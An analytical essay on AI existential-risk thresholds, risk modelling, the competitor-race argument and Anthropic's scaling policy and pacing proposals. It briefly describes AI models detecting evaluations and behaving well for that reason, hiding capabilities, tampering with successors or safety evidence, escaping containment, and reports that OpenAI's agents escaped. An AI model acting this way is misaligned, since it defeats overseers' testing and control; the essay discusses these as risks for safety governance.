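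The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top-tier journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers, who understood the theory and knew the stakes, overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

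The safety case for Brookhaven's collider also had a gap. One influential paper put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that physicists had relied too heavily on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see that their own planet had survived even if most others had been destroyed. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake did no harm.

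Physicists have sometimes claimed far more certainty than this record supports. Johnson reports that one physicist speaking at Oxford mentioned probabilities below 10^(−40) for a black-hole disaster at CERN. Nobody can be that sure of a theory, though he may well have been right that the disaster was impossible.

Some people object that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so dropping the pencil is no more dangerous than holding it. Others object that an error in the calculation could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. That may be so for a moderate risk, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher.

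A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1 in 90 million. The physicists who studied the risk from black holes at CERN used three arguments, each of which would still work if the previous one failed.

AI developers find this much harder, because most of their evidence comes from the behavior of the same model. If a model can detect when people are testing it and behaves well for that reason, a hundred good test results may provide little more evidence of safety than one. So no developer can currently show that a potentially dangerous action carries a risk below 1 in 10 billion, even if the risk is that low.

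### Should a risk threshold decide?

A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm above which an action is not acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds. The companies instead used capability thresholds, which require added safeguards or a halt when a model has a stated ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon.

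The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself. A model with a dangerous ability may do little damage if no malicious person can access it. Risk thresholds also allow a company to treat different dangers consistently. Without them, it could accept a much higher risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Like any commitment made in advance, a risk threshold also makes an alarming result harder to explain away. Risk thresholds leave engineers free to choose how to reduce the risk, which is useful because safeguards soon become outdated.

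The strongest argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of the risk are so poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand little about why AI systems fail. The relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. A general-purpose model also has more possible consequences than anyone can list. Another objection is that people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already decide this implicitly each time they release a model.

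A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to understate their risks. To make this harder, they could divide a risk into steps and have a different assessor estimate the chance of each one. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that terrorists obtain the materials, and another the chance that they release the weapon.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then work out how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded that level. This would help the company set a capability threshold, which it would mainly rely on because testing an ability is much easier than estimating a risk. If a risk estimate still exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or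 a regulator, or run more tests.

This advice is sensible for dangers that leave a record of smaller accidents, but less satisfactory for extinction. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to take other considerations into account, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. A developer could therefore exceed its risk threshold, inform its board and proceed for competitive reasons. The avoidance rule needs at least one limit that a developer cannot override in this way.

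Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are stricter. They think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, and they would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds soon than wait for better data. They also want a margin of safety. For example, if no model should be able to copy itself, the threshold should be set several levels below that ability.

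Raman and colleagues also suggest comparing the limit with the upper end of the plausible range, where a less cautious developer would use the average. Suppose a developer has a limit of 1 in 100,000 and its best estimate of the risk, the average, is 1 in 200,000, but the risk could plausibly be as high as 1 in 5,000. The average is within the limit but the upper end exceeds it, which Raman and colleagues would treat as a reason to gather more evidence.

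But their recommendations do not specify how probable an existential catastrophe must be for the risk to count as appreciable. They count large-scale discrimination and mass unemployment as "intolerable" risks, along with weapons and loss of control, and most of their thresholds describe abilities or outcomes rather than probabilities. Their examples of how a developer could add probabilities to these thresholds use the placeholders "x%", "y%" and "z%".

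### What risk models cannot do yet

Risk modelling is meant to fill in those letters by tracing the steps from an AI system's abilities to some harm and estimating the probability of each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how well this works, mainly for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control.

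The field has no agreed structure for such models, and most of them treat the steps as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose a disaster can happen only if three safeguards fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the total risk is 1 in a million. If one unexpected ability would defeat all three, the risk is close to 1 in 100. Modelling the connections properly takes a lot of work, since even ten quantities have 45 possible pairs.

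Nobody can check the models' results against past disasters, as insurers can with flood models, and the models include only scenarios that someone has thought of. Participants therefore suggested that many current estimates may be lower bounds on the risk. But a developer who wants to show that a risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

Loss of control is one of the least developed areas. It has no historical cases and no equivalent of the standard catalogue of attack methods that cybersecurity specialists share. More detailed models might not help, because detail built on poor data can give a false impression of accuracy.

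The models are more useful for comparing safeguards. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same safeguard would prevent the most. Jackson and colleagues want developers to use several imperfect models together, as weather forecasters do, and to use the differences between their results to identify which assumptions matter. This could help a developer choose its precautions, but it could not show that the remaining risk of extinction is below 1 in 100,000.

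### What insiders and surveys say

Many people in the field give much higher figures than any of these limits. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also trained models, of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A 10% chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Spread evenly over ten years, it is about 1% a year, roughly 100,000 times the yearly limit in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

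Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" but does not give a number (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Earlier estimates were also high. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes Toby Ord, the lead author of *Probing the Improbable*, who put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century at one in ten. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites a survey of 738 AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Most respondents to the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers gave 10% or more. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they don't show a trend, and their average would not be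 meaningful.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages have no data behind them and make guesses look scientific. She is right that they are personal judgments, but that doesn't show that the risk is small. Price notes in *Big bang, low bar* that risk managers in many fields have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert opinion, because doing nothing is also a choice.

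Substantive arguments also support a lower figure. Franzen, a technology journalist, believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value human survival, and that people would have other powerful AIs to help defend them. The defense argument is stronger, because great intelligence does not guarantee concern for anyone else.

In a September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, 64% of respondents thought advanced AI was very or somewhat likely to eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen notes that Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party and that a think tank has criticized its AI polling for leading questions. In another poll that month, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

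These surveys asked people how large the risk is, not how large a risk they would accept. A survey that Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* comes closer to the second question. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### From a forecast to a decision

Hubinger's 10% forecast covers everything that every developer, government and criminal might do with AI over ten years, including attempts to make it safer. The avoidance rule applies to individual actions, and most actions in AI development contribute little or nothing to that total risk. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the current risks low. Someone could agree with his forecast and still think, without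 contradiction, that releasing today's model is safe.

If a forecast of 10% total risk is right, some actions must together account for that 10%. Spread equally over 1,000 decisions, it would come to about 1 in 10,000 for each. Even over 10,000 decisions, it would be about 1 in 100,000 each, so a single decision would carry as much risk as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* would allow in a century. The risk is probably very uneven, with a few decisions, such as handing AI research over to AI systems, carrying most of it. Some actions, including good safety research, would reduce the total.

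Anyone using the forecast to judge a particular action would therefore have to explain how that action changes the total risk. A developer who believes the forecast can't assume that its own share is negligible just because it is taking one step among many. It would also be a mistake for a critic to calculate the expected deaths from one company's latest release as if that release carried the entire 10% risk.

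### A number, a pathway or a failure to show safety

A risk could count as appreciable if its probability is above a set threshold. A numerical threshold can cover the total risk from many actions and be divided among companies, and outsiders can see when a developer has changed it. But the workshop's participants found that nobody can yet estimate the risk of losing control of AI well enough to rely on a number alone.

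A risk could also count as appreciable if there is a credible pathway to disaster, meaning a step-by-step account of how the action could lead to extinction or permanent loss of control, with no step that informed people can rule out. This definition excludes pencils and spam filters without requiring a probability estimate. But a pathway can be credible and still extremely unlikely. Koessler and colleagues criticize companies for considering whether an ability could cause great harm while neglecting how likely the harm is, which can make capability thresholds too restrictive.

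Price discusses an extreme form of this worry, Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are very far from tiny. This answer works well for AI development as a whole, but less well for a single training run, whose risk may be tiny. A pathway test can also miss a danger that nobody has imagined.

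On a third interpretation, a risk is appreciable until the developer has shown that it is not. Raman and colleagues favor this "affirmative safety" approach, in which developers must present evidence that their models are safe and governments need the capacity to check it. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the most about its model and can pay for the research. But no one can show that an action has zero risk, and a developer that may choose its own standard of proof can easily meet it. This interpretation therefore still needs a numerical threshold, or at least a standard set by someone other than the developer.

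The three ideas work better together. An action would need review if there were a credible pathway from it to existential catastrophe. Its risk would then count as appreciable until the developer had shown that the total risk from its whole programme, including the chance that its analysis is wrong, was below its share of a limit set in advance.

Britain's nuclear limits already work somewhat like this. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Many industries that use two limits require operators whose risk falls between them to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This middle range serves much the same purpose as the words "whenever possible" in the avoidance rule.

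The choice of limit is less urgent than the huge spread in the table suggests. A 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction from handing over AI research would mean 8 million expected deaths from one decision, ten times what the loosest limit in the table would allow in a year. The exact limit will matter more if developers learn to make credible risk estimates much lower than 1 in 1,000.

Until then, a developer's best evidence of safety is usually that its model cannot complete some necessary step of the pathway. If a model cannot carry out long plans without help, for example, its developer can rule out the pathways that depend on long plans without having to estimate a tiny probability. Capability thresholds are useful for this reason, provided the tests are good and the model is not hiding what it can do. As models improve, they will complete more of the steps, and developers will have to rely more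 on safeguards whose chance of failure they cannot yet measure.

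## When is it possible to avoid the risk if competitors will not?

A developer can accept that its next model carries an appreciable existential risk and still build it, reasoning that a less careful company will build a similar one anyway. The avoidance rule seems to allow this, since it calls for avoiding such risks only "whenever possible". If the argument works for one developer, it works for most, because nearly every developer can name a competitor it considers less careful.

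### Four readings of "whenever possible"

Taken literally, avoiding a risk is possible if the developer is physically able to do it. Training a large model takes money, electricity and the daily work of many people, which a developer can always withhold, whatever its competitors do. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has complied with the rule on this reading. But a careful company that complied could leave AI development to a careless one and make extinction more likely.

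A company might instead count avoidance as possible only if the business would survive it. The duty would then depend on the company's finances, so a start-up with three months of money left could run almost any risk, while a rich company would have few excuses. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Quartz (2026), so it could presumably survive a pause of some months. A company's survival also seems a weak reason to accept a risk to everyone, just as regulators do not approve an unsafe drug to save its maker from bankruptcy.

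On another reading, a risk is excused only if there is no safer way to reach the same goal. American reviewers of gain-of-function research applied a test like this. For AI, the result depends on how the developer describes its goal. A developer whose stated goal is to cure diseases has safer options, such as building narrower systems or building a general system a few years later, but waiting defeats the goal of having the most capable model before anyone else. The test suits virology better because reviewers can ask whether a safer method would answer the scientific question, and it matters much less who answers it first.

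Finally, avoidance might count as possible only if abstaining does not leave the world in greater danger. This reading is closest to the strong presumption defended earlier, which can be overridden only when every alternative, including waiting, carries a higher existential risk. It is also the hardest to dismiss, because the rule itself is meant to protect humanity from existential risk. Most of the argument about competitors concerns this reading.

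### Two developers

Suppose only two companies can build the most advanced AI, and one is more careful than the other. The figures below are invented.

| What happens | Risk of extinction | Expected deaths, from 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5% | 400 million |
| Only the careful developer stops | 6% | 480 million |
| Both stop | 0.5% | 40 million |

If the careful developer stops alone, its competitor takes the lead, hires some of its staff and feels less pressure to match its safety work, so the total risk rises by one percentage point. The careful developer's marginal risk, which is the change in total risk from its continuing given what the competitor will do, is therefore minus one point. By continuing, it saves 80 million lives in expectation. This arithmetic is correct as long as the competitor will in fact continue.

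The other developer probably doesn't think of itself as careless. If it believes the same figures with the names swapped, it continues for the same reason. Each company can then claim to be lowering the risk by one percentage point, although together they have raised it from 0.5% to 5%. These marginal risks don't add up to the total because each company treats the other's behavior as fixed.

This situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each settles for a hare unless he trusts the other to turn up. If the competitor stopped, a developer who cared only about extinction would want to stop too, assuming that carrying on alone is riskier than 0.5%. The developers would then need confidence in each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so they need somebody to enforce the deal. A developer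 who would make a fortune by carrying on alone may be in that position, so the difficulty of reaching agreement depends partly on how much developers care about extinction compared with winning.

The careful developer should also consider whether its competitor might follow its example. If that has probability *q*, the expected risk after stopping is

0.5*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − 5.5*q* percent,

which is below 5% whenever *q* is greater than about 18%. On these figures, then, the careful developer should stop alone if it has even a one in five chance of bringing the other along. Marginal-risk reasoning favors continuing only if the developer has little influence.

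### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic put this reasoning into company policy in September 2023, when it published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the original promise as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. If a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards, the company would have to pause until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic later said that this requirement applied whatever other developers did.

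Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the same reason as the careful developer. The risk to society depends on every developer, and if one paused while the others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

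In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
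- The US government had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. RAND, a research organization, describes the security needed against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Relaxing the pledge openly is better than keeping it in name only. Still, the third reason is an odd one for relaxing it. If nobody can make a very dangerous model secure, that is normally a reason not to build it, and the pledge was meant for this kind of case. It supports relaxing the pledge only when combined with the argument about competitors.

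The pledge also seems to have done some good. Anthropic says it led the company to build stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic kept its pledge while the safeguards were affordable and withdrew it before they became very expensive, so nobody knows whether it would have paused at that point.

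### When Anthropic would still hold back

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. In an appendix, it adds promises for three situations, two of which involve a "highly capable" model. In the current version, that means a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

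| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
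| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Suppose both developers in the example adopted the policy word for word, and neither had a clear lead or could show that its models were safe. Neither would have to stop, and the risk would stay at 5%.

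Anthropic's standard of evidence also favors going ahead. The company must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, who keep much of their work secret. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, in which case it would use its best judgment. If the avoidance rule is read as a presumption, an equally unsure developer would have to hold back.

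Anthropic puts some limits on marginal-risk arguments. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. But the policy defines the argument in terms of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the two-developer example, most of the other company's risk is avoidable if the two can agree to stop.

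Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, revised the threshold for automated research but did not change the three promises. Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

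### A threshold and a delay

Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if AI can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. On November 9, the company stated that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The next day, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it reported that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement.

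A promise that depends on a threshold is useful only if someone notices in time that the company has crossed it. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it has in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner reports that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

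The appendix probably did not require a delay in November. Several leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, it would also have been hard to show that every competitor had its risks under control.

Anthropic held back anyway. News emerged on November 30 that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives safety and security concerns as the reason. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to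 help improve future ones, and the wait may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

So a leading company can hold back, at least briefly, without waiting for its competitors to agree. This doesn't refute the argument for dropping the pledge, which was about pauses long enough for a competitor to take the lead. A year might be long enough for that, though a month would not. But a developer that claims it cannot pause alone now has to specify how long a pause it means.

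### Calls for a way to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. It conceded that one company could more easily pause alone, but thought this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. The same week, OpenAI argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Neither argument gave a company a reason to slow down by itself.

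In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that automated research could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

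The signatories wanted the means to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, so some of the people who felt unable to slow down alone helped run the companies that would have to do it. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The statement is good evidence that many insiders believe their situation resembles the two-developer example, but weaker evidence that their companies would stop if the others did, because signing it did not commit anyone to stopping.

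In September, Amodei went further and said he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" by comparison, so there is now a much better answer to what researchers would do with the extra time.

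Amodei proposed three steps toward pacing, by which he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training or technical progress:

1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. This needs the other companies and, for some kinds of agreement, government help.
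3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The step Anthropic took alone makes promises easier to check but does not slow AI progress. The steps that would slow it depend on others.

Competitors responded quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right". Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea as an advantage for China and called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that shifting focus toward safety would have drawbacks, but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in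 American companies. He also said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026).

Agreeing on the details has proved harder. In October, Altman told his staff about three proposals for pacing. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover that pacing is difficult and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method is even harder.

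In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to the industry policing itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. A slowdown may well protect whichever company is ahead when it begins, which is a good reason for someone other than that company to set the terms. It doesn't show that companies should keep racing at the present speed, and Amodei himself wants governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's first step.

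### Reasons for continuing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that people could not build it safely, "we would stop".

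He also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them and whether they will hold back a model that looks wrong, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Anthropic can therefore lower the total risk through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that responsible practices are workable and market forces push other companies to copy them. When a recruit says that one of these practices attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

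This marginal-risk argument assumes that the company has a lot of influence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a pause would achieve nothing. In the two-developer example, the careful company should stop if it has more than an 18% chance of getting its competitor to stop too. If a company's example is as powerful as Amodei believes, the company has to explain why others would copy its safety practices but not its restraint. The best answer is probably that restraint costs more, because a competitor can adopt a new safeguard and keep selling its product, but a pause takes away the product. That is plausible for a long pause, but less so for short delays that a competitor could match.

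Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will go well if everyone does their job. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. By racing to the front to set an example, Anthropic also encourages others to race. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though less powerfully.

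In the invented example, the careful developer assumed that stopping would raise the risk from 5% to 6%. But if, as Mowshowitz objects, its presence also makes its competitor hurry, stopping might lower the risk to 4%, and it should stop. The decision depends on whether stopping would raise or lower the risk by one percentage point, and nobody can estimate the total risk that accurately. The developer making the estimate also has billions of dollars at stake.

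Anthropic's critics put the charge more bluntly in November in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include Soares, whose 2017 sentence supplied the rule's wording, as well as Price and Hendrycks. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, also signed. He is a prominent advocate of faster AI development, so the signatories cannot all want Anthropic to slow down.

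The charge that Anthropic weakened its commitments is accurate, because it withdrew a commitment to pause and replaced it with narrower ones. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic published with a long explanation, but it better describes the November threshold, which the company disclosed in a prospectus. The statement does not address Amodei's main argument, that the world would be in more danger if Anthropic left the race to others. Its signatories could reply that every company in the race can make the same argument.

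Amodei's promise to stop is narrower than the avoidance rule, because it would take effect only if Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely. A developer might believe that safe AI is possible in principle but that its next model, built under present conditions, carries a 5% risk of extinction. The promise would let it go ahead, even though the avoidance rule would count that 5% against doing so. Anthropic would also decide for itself when its beliefs had changed.

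### Does the exception empty the rule?

If each developer decides for itself whether stopping would make things worse, the exception makes the rule ineffective. Every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and the total risk can be ten times higher than necessary without anyone breaking the rule. Removing the exception isn't attractive either, because the rule could then require the careful developer to stop even if stopping raised the risk from 5% to 6%.

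The subject of Soares's sentence is "we", which suggests reading "possible" as possible for the developers as a group. In the example, the two companies can bring the risk down to 0.5% only by acting together. On that reading, the rule requires both to stop, and each company's share of the duty is to do what it can to bring about a joint stop.

A conditional pledge is the easiest way to start. The careful developer promises to stop if its competitor stops, and gives up nothing if the competitor refuses. Once both have made the promise, they can both stop. Anthropic's three promises are also conditional, but on its lead or its competitors' safety measures. An offer by competitors to stop would not trigger any of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a policy framework on the speed of AI research that Anthropic plans to publish in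 January. That framework would be a natural place for such a pledge.

Developers would then need to check that others had kept their word. Anthropic warned in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to cheat is enormous. This is a serious problem, but the checks may not have to be perfect. Suppose the careful developer thinks its competitor has a probability *p* of secretly continuing after a joint agreement. Its expected risk under the agreement is

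0.5(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 0.5 + 5.5*p* percent,

which is better than 5% as long as *p* is below about 82%. On these figures it should accept an agreement that the other side will probably break, because being cheated adds only one point to the risk while success removes 4.5. If being cheated would instead raise the risk to 20%, perhaps because a reckless government would gain a decisive lead, *p* would have to be below 23%. Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is partly a concern about this number. People who demand nearly perfect verification should therefore say how much worse they think being cheated would be, and whether they mean a higher risk of extinction or a loss of power and profit.

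A developer who relies on the exception should have to seek agreement even when competitors refuse to stop. It would have to publicly offer to stop jointly, help develop ways to check compliance, and renew the offer as conditions change. Anthropic's requirement to report its efforts to encourage regulation is a mild version of this. Competition law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei wants a waiver from the US government, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for one. A developer can still publicly ask for a waiver and state what it would do if it got one.

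Of the three, this duty does the most to prevent the exception from making the rule meaningless, because it still applies after a competitor refuses. An independent judge needs to decide whether a developer has fulfilled it, since the developer could make an offer that it knows others will reject. The same judge should examine the claim that stopping alone would raise the risk.

If the offers fail and the claim survives review, the careful developer may continue, but only as far as its argument supports. That argument may justify staying close enough to the front to do useful safety research and influence other companies. It does much less to justify building a model more capable than any competitor's, because doing so gives competitors something new to catch up with.

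## How could a developer apply the rule?

To apply the avoidance rule, a developer could list the actions that need a decision, screen each one for a pathway to irreversible harm, estimate the residual risk, look for a safer alternative, get approval, record its reasons and review them later. Outsiders can check the developer's reasons for continuing only if it makes its decisions in a fixed order and writes them down. Companies' frontier safety frameworks already contain parts of this procedure, but they rarely give anyone outside management the power to refuse approval.

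### Which actions need a decision?

At least five kinds of action could lead to harm that nobody can undo. They differ in how much the developer could still take back after a mistake.

| Action | How the harm could become permanent | What the developer could still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The model acts, or someone steals it, before testing is complete | Can delete the model if no copy has left |
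| Using a model internally for AI research | The model tampers with its successors, or with the evidence about their safety | Can return to an earlier model if someone notices |
| Running a hazardous test | The model gets out while its safeguards are off | Can stop the test if the model is still contained |
| Releasing a model to the public | Users get help with a weapon | Can withdraw access, but not the help already given |
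| Releasing a model's weights | Anyone can run, copy and retrain the model | Almost nothing |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that has cleared a model for use through its own servers would need to make a separate decision before publishing the weights, because after publication it could no longer monitor users or withdraw the model.

Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer sees it. Anthropic's policy covers it in risk reports published every three to six months. These must include an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this threshold automatically. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model meets the threshold,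 so the model may already have been at work for weeks. That delay may be acceptable for a recoverable risk, but the avoidance rule requires a decision before the work starts.

The company's new 14-day wait before using a frontier model to improve future models would leave some time for this. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that self-improvement, once it takes off, needs six more generations of Claude models to reach a dangerous level. The waits would then add up to 84 days, which would slow AI progress very little. Two weeks is still better than no time for checking a model before it starts work, though METR's recent assessment of research at Anthropic took over eleven weeks.

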